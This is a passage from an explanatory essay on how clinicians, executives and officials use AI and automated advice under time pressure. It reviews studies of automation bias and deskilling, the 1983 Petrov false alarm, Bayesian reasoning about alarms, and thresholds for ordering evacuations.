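The same problem affects the most encouraging result. In the model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was better than the specialist's first estimate and 0.30 when it was worse. This suggests that the specialists could tell good advice from bad, and they probably could to some extent. But in many of the cases where the AI did better, the first estimate was unusually poor, and a second attempt would often have improved on it even without the AI.

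### Confidence before and after the advice

After each answer, the specialists rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.30 when they worked alone and 3.64 with the AI. Specialists who were more confident in an unaided estimate later relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point of confidence (p = 0.050). Reliance was 0.08 higher for each point of confidence in the AI-assisted answer (p < 0.001). More experienced specialists also relied on the AI less.

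The second of these links does not show that confidence makes people dependent on AI, because the specialists rated their confidence when they submitted the final estimate and may have felt surer because their answer matched the AI's. Agreement is a much weaker reason for confidence when one person has already seen the other's answer than when both have judged the sample separately. A hospital therefore should not treat a doctor's confidence after seeing the advice as an independent check on it. Time pressure also barely changed the specialists' confidence, which averaged 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group that appears to use the same answers.

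The experiment tested time pressure, not acute stress. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists are usually under pressure from a backlog of samples rather than a time limit on each one, and a wrong estimate does not put a life at risk within minutes.

### Time to form a view and time to check the advice

A clinician can use time before seeing the advice to form a view, and time afterward to check the advice against it. The pathology experiment displayed the AI's estimate alongside the image, so its countdown reduced the time for both.

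Other researchers have varied the timing, mostly with people who were not specialists. In *Deciding fast and slow*, a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task. With more time, they were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) asked participants for a first answer before showing them any advice, and limited the time before and after the advice separately. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time after the advice, but the effect of time before the advice depended on the task. Hou and colleagues cite this experiment for nearly the opposite claim, that enough time after advice reduces blind adherence.

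The two results are compatible if people tend to stick with whichever answer comes first. Extra time helped Rastogi's participants move away from the machine's answer and Cao's participants move away from their own. More time after the advice therefore does not guarantee that clinicians will avoid over-relying on it, but the time helps when they use it to look for evidence about which answer is right.

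*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, reports that people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before giving their first answer rather than after. The speed is attractive in an emergency, but a clinician who sees the advice first has no independent view to compare it with.

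Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested what clinicians do when a recommendation arrives late. Thirty-five clinicians with trauma training worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each, they heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings during the report. In the remaining six, the display also gave recommendations on transfusion and neurosurgery after the report ended. Three of these 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

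Clinicians' odds of making the right decision were 1.8 times as high with findings and recommendations as with no support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Findings alone made no significant difference. But in 134 of the 408 decisions that were meant to come with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared.

Clinicians who were still on the case when the recommendation appeared rarely changed the answer they had already chosen. This protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice. They kept their answer in 51 of the 66 cases where it was wrong and the recommendation was right, and gave it up in only two of the 31 cases where the reverse was true.

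This makes the overall improvement puzzling. Of the final answers that clinicians chose during the spoken report, 64 per cent were right in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55 per cent in the cases where the display showed only findings. The two displays offered the same kind of help at that point, so some of the gain probably has another source, such as easier cases or chance.

Clinicians may also defer to AI more at a real bedside than in an anonymous online test. One surgical resident told the researchers, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Others worried that ignoring a recommendation would make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble.

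### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Physicians with more time can still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were error-free for half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

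| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those cases. About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so they followed its wrong advice even though nobody required them to use it.

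The trial had no group without AI, which makes the harm hard to isolate. In the three critical cases, one group received good advice and the other received bad advice, so the gap between their scores combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The result is still relevant to newer models, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and a more accurate model can still be wrong. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and found that physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they were shown how accurate the advice was likely to be.

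*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks, using suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

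Experience therefore helped but did not prevent large losses. The ten accurate suggestions at the start probably made the problem worse, and the same could happen with a good product in a hospital. Users of a system that has been right all month get little practice in catching its mistakes and have a fair reason to check it less.

### What ambulance crews want from a tool

Mastrianni's clinicians worked at a screen, with no patient in front of them. Hou and colleagues asked 25 emergency clinicians about work under acute stress. Nine said that under such stress they fall back on their training rather than perform better than usual. Crews also described tunnel vision, which is concentrating so hard on one urgent task that they miss other important information.

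Clinicians often start with poor information. One dispatch system labels every injury "injury major", from a hurt toe to an amputation, and one clinician had answered calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. An AI that relied on the dispatch notes would start with the same mistakes.

The researchers sorted the crews' ideas for AI by stage of the call, partly using their own knowledge of the work.

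| Stage of the call | What crews wanted |
|---|---|
| Dispatch and drive to the scene | A written record of speech, a log of events and checks for mistakes |
| Arrival and first contact with the patient | The same record and log, with protocol reminders from first contact |
| Assessment, treatment and drive to the hospital | Protocol steps, dose calculations, help in reading heart traces, possible diagnoses, and a check on the drug and dose |
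| At the hospital and afterwards | Help with writing the report |

Most of these ideas would leave the crew to decide what to do. A running record keeps track of details that are harder to remember under stress, and a dose check comes after the clinician has chosen a drug. But a suggested diagnosis could influence clinicians before they have formed their own view. Crews saw few uses for AI when first reaching a patient, and Hou and colleagues argue that clinicians must be fully in charge at that point.

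Attention is another constraint. Nearly all the equipment crews already use needs their eyes and hands, which they also need for the patient. Fifteen of the 25 worried that AI would add to their mental load or interrupt their work. Spoken output would leave their eyes free, but it would compete with the radio and colleagues' voices.

Hou and colleagues recommend that in the most serious calls a tool should only collect data in the background and require nothing from the crew. This is sensible because stress impairs working memory, but it conflicts with what the crews wanted, which was mostly help with assessment and treatment. They may have wanted this partly because the researchers had asked them to imagine an AI that was 100 per cent accurate and so needed no checking. With a real tool, a stressed clinician would have to judge whether it was right. The study is therefore better evidence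 of where crews feel they need help than of whether AI would provide it.

It also relied on recollections and did not measure physiological stress. The pathology and trauma experiments recorded no heart rates or hormone levels either. The paramedics in LeBlanc's stressful simulation had no AI, but they kept to their checklists while communicating worse. Stressed crews might therefore follow an AI's protocol prompt well but fail to notice, or to tell a colleague, that it did not fit the patient. Testing this would require a similar simulation with AI prompts, some of them wrong.

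### Does regular use of AI weaken skill?

Nine of the 25 emergency clinicians feared that AI would lead to over-reliance and loss of skill, especially among less experienced colleagues. Researchers have measured something similar in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a multicentre study in which Budzyń and colleagues tested how well doctors found adenomas without the software once they were used to working with it.

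HMP Global Learning Network reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 before the centres adopted it and 648 afterwards. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, in about six of every 100 colonoscopies the doctor found no adenoma but would previously have found one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that higher detection rates reduce later cancers and deaths.

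However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to a colonoscopy without AI, so the patients examined without it before and after the software arrived may have differed. Once the software was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the rest. Differences in age and sex do not explain the drop, since adjusting for them made it slightly larger (the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the software arrived went from about 0.73 to 0.69). But patients could have differed in other ways, such as why they needed the examination. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or another change at the same time could have lowered the detection rate.

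Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may search less actively when the boxes are missing, and might recover within a few days. Budzyń and colleagues refer to a possible "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which fits either explanation. Following the same doctors for several months after removing the software would help show whether the drop was a lapse in attention or a lasting loss of skill.

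More reassuringly, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from the software over time. A good tool could plausibly teach beginners what an adenoma looks like while making experts less watchful, so an average across all doctors could hide either effect.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that military commanders' intuition erodes in the same way when they repeatedly defer to AI and get less practice judging for themselves.

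If clinicians' skill does decline, it makes sense for them to rely more on AI. Suppose a pathologist and an AI both have a typical error of 14 points, so that the best weight for the AI's advice is 0.5. If the pathologist's error grows to 20 points through lack of practice, the best weight rises to 0.67. But the pathologist would also be less able to recognise the AI's mistakes and would make worse estimates whenever it was unavailable.

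## Executives forecasting with a chatbot

When executives make a forecast, nobody can tell them at the time whether a chatbot is improving their judgment, because the outcome is not yet known. *Research*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast a share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts afterwards, while those who talked to their peers made better ones.

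### The Nvidia forecasts

Participants looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip company whose shares had soared with demand for AI, and privately forecast the share price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone submitted a second forecast afterwards. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises the results.

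| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy, compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimal places | More common | Less common |

The researchers read decimal places as a sign of overconfidence, because someone who forecasts $142.35 seems to claim more precision than someone who says $140. But participants may have copied a figure that ChatGPT had given to the cent. The researchers could have measured confidence more directly by asking each person for a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the price.

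The accuracy result depends on a single event. Both groups started with similar forecasts, which became less accurate when raised and more accurate when lowered, so Nvidia's price probably ended the month below what most participants had first expected. If it had ended well above, the ChatGPT users would have looked like the better forecasters after the same conversations. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how executives respond to advice than of how good the advice was.

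### Five explanations

The researchers offer five explanations but did not test them separately. The first is that ChatGPT extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise and had no live market data to correct it. This is plausible, although the peer groups had seen the same rising chart. Live data would not necessarily have helped. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving language models news improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

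Another explanation is that many executives were impressed by ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers and gave them more weight than their own judgment. That could explain why their forecasts changed, but not why they became more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which advice labelled as AI lowered people's confidence when it disagreed with them, especially if they rejected it. ChatGPT may have raised confidence in the Nvidia experiment because it mostly agreed with executives who were already hopeful.

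The researchers also suggest that people feel a "fear of heights" when they see a soaring price, and that ChatGPT does not. This is the weakest of the five explanations, because a chatbot can list reasons the price might fall without feeling afraid, if someone asks for them.

A fourth explanation is that executives in the peer groups heard different views and moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive. Some of their gain in accuracy may have come from averaging. Suppose the price ends at $130 and three executives first forecast $120, $135 and $150. Their errors average about $12, but if all three adopt the average forecast of $135, each is wrong by only $5. Averaging does not change the group's mean, so it cannot explain the $2.20 fall. Social pressure might explain the fall, but it could raise forecasts in another group if people there worry about looking foolish for doubting a boom.

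The last explanation, an illusion of knowledge, has the best support from other research. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to that advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent. Confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove it.

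The Nvidia experiment cannot separate these explanations because the two kinds of consultation differed in several ways. A peer group had several members, each of whom had just made a forecast and might have read that week's market news, whereas ChatGPT was a single source without live data. No participants were assigned to reconsider their forecasts alone or to consult both ChatGPT and peers. Participants were also forecasting a month ahead, with no emergency, so the experiment did not test forecasting under acute stress.

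### What newer models change

Current AI systems forecast much better than the ChatGPT model in that experiment. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the answer. The researchers then measured the correlation between each predicted ranking and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79 per cent of the pairs of ventures in the right order.

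Combining people with AI did not beat the best model. But the researchers could identify that model only after the results were in, and an executive has to choose one beforehand. Thirty ventures are a fairer test than one share, but they are still one kind of forecast. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Csaszar cautioned against announcing a "chess moment" for strategy.

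Results on other subjects are similar. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) found that more capable models seem to predict the results of economics studies better than older ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system searches for current information, so it avoids the main handicap of the ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that matching a fixed set of old forecasts is not the same as competing with people who are forecasting now. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new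 round with superforecasters.

These tests mostly measured AI working alone. An executive who consults a better model should get better advice, but may still misuse it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. The Nvidia result therefore does not generalize to everyone who forecasts with a chatbot.

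### A chatbot and a three-minute limit

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) came closer to the conditions of an urgent decision. All 348 participants had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Each watched pitch videos for two start-ups, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the one they expected to succeed. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each start-up and 20 seconds to choose.

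| Share who chose the successful start-up | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without chatbot | 62% | 54% |
| With chatbot | 66% | 65% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Under the time limit, the chatbot's advantage was 10.5 percentage points, but a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4 to 25, so the chatbot might have helped a good deal or not at all. The hurried group with the chatbot was also much smaller than the one without it (71 people against 105), perhaps because the researchers excluded people who did not use the chatbot or did not complete the task properly. If those people would have chosen badly, the group's 65 per cent is too high. Everyone judged the same two start-ups, so the result again depends on a single outcome.

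The chatbot had a clearer effect on how people felt. Chatbot users reported more information overload with and without the time limit. They also felt more time pressure, even though they had as much time as the others. Under the limit, the average rating of time pressure was 5.56 with the chatbot and 4.26 without it. Writing prompts and reading answers took time that participants could have spent thinking. A tool meant to relieve a hurried leader could therefore add to the load, as many of the emergency clinicians feared.

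### Does good advice make bad advice more persuasive?

*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a randomised study at the University of Stavanger in Norway, tests whether leaders who have received helpful AI advice become more likely to follow misleading advice later. Rønning registered the design in June. Each participant works through three cases.

| Case | The trap | AI advice |
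|---|---|---|
| Value a warehouse | The seller suggests $5.2 million, but comparable sales imply $4.44 million | Helpful: use $4.44 million |
| Judge whether a job candidate who passed a test is "elite" | The test is 95 per cent accurate, but only 1 per cent of candidates are elite | Helpful: the probability is about 16 per cent |
| Decide whether to finish a $90 million AI project | The money is already spent, and a launch would probably lose more | Misleading: spend another $10 million and launch |

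In every case, the treatment group gives a first answer, sees the advice and may revise. The control group gets advice only in the third case. The main measure is how far each group then moves towards the misleading recommendation. All the messages are prewritten and follow much the same format, so the bad advice looks as careful as the good. The bad advice includes a warning that stopping the project would be "loss aversion", but it relies on the sunk-cost fallacy of treating past spending as a reason to continue.

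This design mainly tests reliance on later advice, not unaided judgment. But both groups answer the third case before seeing any advice on it, and Rønning planned to compare those first answers to check that the groups were balanced. A difference between the groups would be some evidence that earlier advice had changed leaders' unaided judgment.

Data collection ended on 1 September, and Rønning had posted no results when he last updated the registration on 6 November. He recruited only 102 eligible leaders against a target of 200. If 40 per cent of the control group ended up choosing the bad advice, about 67 per cent of the treatment group would have to do so for a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against smaller effects.

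### Advice as personal insurance

Executives may also follow AI because doing so protects them if the decision turns out badly. In an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, 140 senior American executives considered the same investment in a new technology and were told that an AI system had recommended it. Depending on their decision-making style, some were willing to invest up to 18 per cent more than others. The article calls one type "delegators", who largely hand the decision to AI to reduce their own risk and may treat its recommendation as a "personal insurance policy". Executives who habitually postpone decisions were happy to delegate to AI.

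An invented example shows how the insurance can change a decision. An executive thinks an investment has a 40 per cent chance of success. The executive would lose 10 points of reputation by investing and failing, or by declining an investment that then succeeds. The expected loss is 6 points for investing (0.6 × 10) and 4 for declining (0.4 × 10), so the executive declines. If an AI system recommends the investment, the executive can blame the system for a failure and would lose only 4 points. The expected loss from investing falls to 2.4 points (0.6 × 4), so the executive invests, even though the company still has a 60 per cent chance of losing its money.

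The experiment gives only modest support for this account. The article has no mention of a group that received the same recommendation from a person, or no recommendation at all, so the executives might have differed just as much without AI. A consultant's report can provide the same cover, but a chatbot is cheaper, and an executive can keep rephrasing the question until the answer is convenient. Such cover might not protect a director in court.

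Surveys suggest that executives do rely on AI, but perhaps for a different reason. The research company Charter asked 5,002 American office workers who use AI whether they trust it more than their own judgment. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8 per cent of executives said yes, compared with 16.3 per cent of workers who manage nobody, but notes that the survey did not measure whether they follow AI's advice on important decisions. Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, thinks this is because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If he is right, many executives are careless with AI because they already feel safe, and do not need it to protect them if a decision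 goes wrong.

### What colleagues add

A board can ask a colleague afterwards why they supported a plan, and the colleague has a reputation to lose. A chatbot cannot answer for a decision in this way, and consulting one may weaken the leader's own sense of having made it. In the start-up experiment, Kanis and colleagues found that chatbot users felt less ownership of their lists of pros and cons and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. A leader affected this way would find it harder to defend the choice to an inquiry.

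Discussion can also leave nobody feeling responsible, much as the officers on the *Vincennes* each relied on someone else's report. One named person should therefore make the decision after hearing the others. Having to explain that decision may also improve the person's judgment over time, according to an untested theoretical model described in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026). In the same model, managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually lose judgment.

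Colleagues improve a forecast mainly by knowing or noticing different things. The same seems to hold for AI models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that reviewing one another's work improved the models' forecasts only when the models were different. Five executives who privately ask the same chatbot before a meeting may all arrive with the same mistake. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend getting a preliminary assessment from AI and then debating it as a team. It would be safer for each member to write down a view before seeing the AI's assessment.

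### What a test of crisis decisions would need

A chatbot that forecasts well in ordinary conditions may still give bad advice in a crisis. heise online's *AI as boss* describes a business simulation in which GPT-4o beat the best students and managers on almost every measure but handled market shocks badly. Newer models may do better, but testing this would require a simulation that includes such shocks.

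The study would also need a decision the leader cannot reverse, such as whether to shut down a chemical plant, with new and partly wrong information arriving before the deadline. Researchers would have to induce acute stress in half the participants and confirm it by measuring heart rate or cortisol. The speech in the Trier test might not be stressful enough for executives who give speeches every week.

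Within each half, some leaders would decide alone, some with a colleague, some with a chatbot and some with both. All would need access to the same facts, and some of the advice would have to be wrong. Each leader should face several scenarios, as the navy's eight teams did, so that one lucky outcome could not determine the result. Afterwards, the researchers could ask the leaders to explain each decision without looking at the chatbot's answers. Recruitment would be difficult, since Rønning found only 102 leaders for a short online study. But researchers could start with the crisis exercises that many companies already hold.

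## Acting on a probability: missile warnings and evacuation orders

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer system reported that American nuclear missiles were in flight, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether to believe it. An officer in that position has to estimate how likely an attack is, and someone also has to decide how likely it must be before the country acts. A mayor who receives a flood warning at night faces the same two tasks, and software can do only the estimating.

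### What the satellites reported

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command post south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, and soon reported four more launches. The signal had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks.

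Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he expected any American attack to be massive and decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. The satellites had joined the warning system only that year, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. He even found it suspicious that the alert had passed so many checks. He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

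Petrov was not sure of his decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he put the odds at even and said he had no time to think about whether he might start a world war. But *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) quotes him as saying he didn't want to be responsible for starting one. These accounts of his motives differ even though both interviews date from 2015, so they are less dependable than his account of what was on the screen.

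The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce glare, but near the equinox that angle could increase it.

This also explains how an alert could be both "highly reliable" and false. If all the checks used the same satellite signal, a reflection that looked enough like a missile's exhaust to pass one check could pass them all. The rating probably measured how well the signal matched a launch, not how likely it was that the United States had launched anything.

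### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Bayes' rule connects the two. It combines the evidence with the base rate, which is how often the event happens at all:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of an attack given that the alarm has sounded. P(alarm) covers both true and false alarms:

P(alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)

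Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 nights without an attack. Suppose also that an attack comes on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In a million nights, the detector would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms would be real, so even with a detector this accurate, the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 9 per cent.

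The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which no sensor can measure. An officer who thought the political tension in 1983 made an attack ten times as likely would put the probability of a real attack at about 50 per cent after a warning from the same detector.

Bayes' rule can also take account of Petrov's argument about the five missiles, which is a second piece of evidence. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. About one of the 99 real alarms and 500 of the 1,000 false ones would then fit the evidence, so the probability of a real attack is about 0.2 per cent.

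The weak point is the assumption that a real attack would be large. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a single rocket rising off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Forden and colleagues explain that an attacker could have used the same path to blind Russia's radars before a larger strike. An officer who dismissed every small launch would miss an attack that began this way.

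### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can make it much clearer whether an alarm is real if its mistakes have different causes from the first sensor's. If a radar were as accurate as the satellites and failed independently of them, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only one of the 1,000 false ones. The chance of an attack when both raised an alarm would then be 99 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes when the sensors share a source of error.

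| Second sensor, after an alarm from the first | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Independent, and raises an alarm | 99% |
| Independent, and silent when it should have detected missiles | 0.1% |
| Raises an alarm, but also picks up half of the first sensor's false alarms | 16% |
| Raises an alarm, but only repeats the first sensor's data | 9% |

If two warning sources share even half of their false alarms, nearly all the benefit of having a second source is lost. If they share all of them, a commander who sees two alarms has only one piece of evidence but may feel as though there were two. The same could happen if several offices passed on one chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship.

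*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct false missile warnings at American command posts. NORAD, the North American air defence command, constantly sent the other posts a message with the number of incoming missiles, partly to test the line. A faulty 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into that number. At 2:25 am on 3 June, the bomber command's display showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also showed 200. Both displays drew on the same corrupted message, so their apparent agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. The officers also had direct data from satellites and some radars, which showed no attack.

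Seven months earlier, someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike into a warning computer. American officials discovered the mistake by checking the raw satellite data, which the tape had not affected. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to view the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not cause false alarms from both at once. A fault in the software that processed their data might still have affected both.

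When a second sensor detects nothing, that is evidence of a false alarm only if the sensor would have detected a real attack by then. Soviet radar could see missiles only once they rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. For the first part of the alarm, the radar would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. Petrov was right to trust the radar more than the satellites, but the lack of an early radar detection gave him little evidence that the alarm was false.

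### When a mayor should order an evacuation

A leader needs more than a probability to decide what to do. Suppose a mayor learns at 11 pm that a flood has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the town before dawn. Let C be the cost of evacuating, which the town incurs whether or not the flood arrives. It includes buses, shelters, lost work, accidents on dark roads and the danger of moving frail people. Let L be the loss that evacuation would avoid if the flood arrived. L consists mainly of deaths and injuries, and excludes ruined houses because evacuation would not save them.

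If the mayor evacuates, the cost is C. If the mayor waits and the probability of a flood is p, the expected loss is p × L. Evacuating is better when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

Suppose the mayor puts C at $3 million and L at $15 million. The threshold is then 3/15, or 20 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is $4.5 million, which is more than the $3 million cost of evacuating, so the mayor should order the evacuation.

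Suppose the forecast is badly calibrated, and floods come on only 10 per cent of the nights when it gives a 30 per cent chance. The true expected loss from waiting is then $1.5 million, less than the $3 million cost of an evacuation, so the mayor should not order one. Over ten such nights, a mayor who trusted the forecast would spend $30 million on evacuations to avoid one loss of $15 million.

A calibration error matters only if it moves the estimated probability across the threshold. In a town with a large nursing home beside the river, L might be $60 million and the threshold 5 per cent. The mayor should evacuate whether the estimate is 30 or 10 per cent.

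The mayor could ask how often floods had followed earlier forecasts of 30 per cent, but a short record is weak evidence of their accuracy. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, ten of them would be followed by one flood or none about 15 per cent of the time. Officers can count false alarms of nuclear attack, but they have no real attacks to count, so nobody can check how often a warning of a given strength would be right.

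The rule also assumes that evacuation works fully and that the mayor must decide now. In practice, the mayor might wait an hour for a better forecast if the roads will stay open, or move the nursing home first. The nursing home has its own C and L, and probably a lower threshold. If a false alarm would make residents less willing to leave next time, C should include that harm.

### The judgment inside a recommendation

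Software can estimate p from rainfall, river levels and past floods. It can also estimate parts of C and L, such as the number of people in the flood zone. But it can't determine how many households are worth disrupting to prevent one death, or how much risk to impose on nursing-home residents to protect their neighbours, so someone who answers to the town should make those judgments.

When a screen shows only "evacuate", whoever set the system's threshold has already decided how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the supplier set it at a 5 per cent chance of flooding because it feared lawsuits over missed floods. "Evacuate" could then mean a 6 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, and a mayor whose own threshold is 20 per cent could not tell which. The mayor might mistake the supplier's view of acceptable risk for a fact about the river.

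A good argument for recommendations is that they spare the mayor from doing arithmetic as the river rises, when acute stress weakens the working memory it requires. The town could also do this by choosing its evacuation threshold in calm weather. The screen would then show something like "flood risk 30 per cent; the town's evacuation threshold is 20". The mayor could see both numbers, would know that the town had chosen the threshold, and could depart from it if conditions that night were unusual, for instance because ice had closed the main road.

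### Do people decide better with a number?

Officials sometimes fear that the public will misunderstand a probability or treat it as an excuse to do nothing. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues have tested this with decisions much like the mayor's. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants used a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid to choose whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a larger penalty.

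The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that turned out not to freeze. Slightly reducing these false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both. Forecasters worried about false alarms may therefore gain more by giving the probability than by issuing slightly fewer warnings.

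*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) summarises the wider programme. Numbers such as "30% chance" helped people distinguish situations that called for precautions from those that didn't, and increased their trust in the forecast. People seem to know that every forecast is uncertain, so they find a forecast more plausible when it includes the uncertainty. People without higher education benefited too, but the benefit depended on presenting the number in a form that suited the decision.

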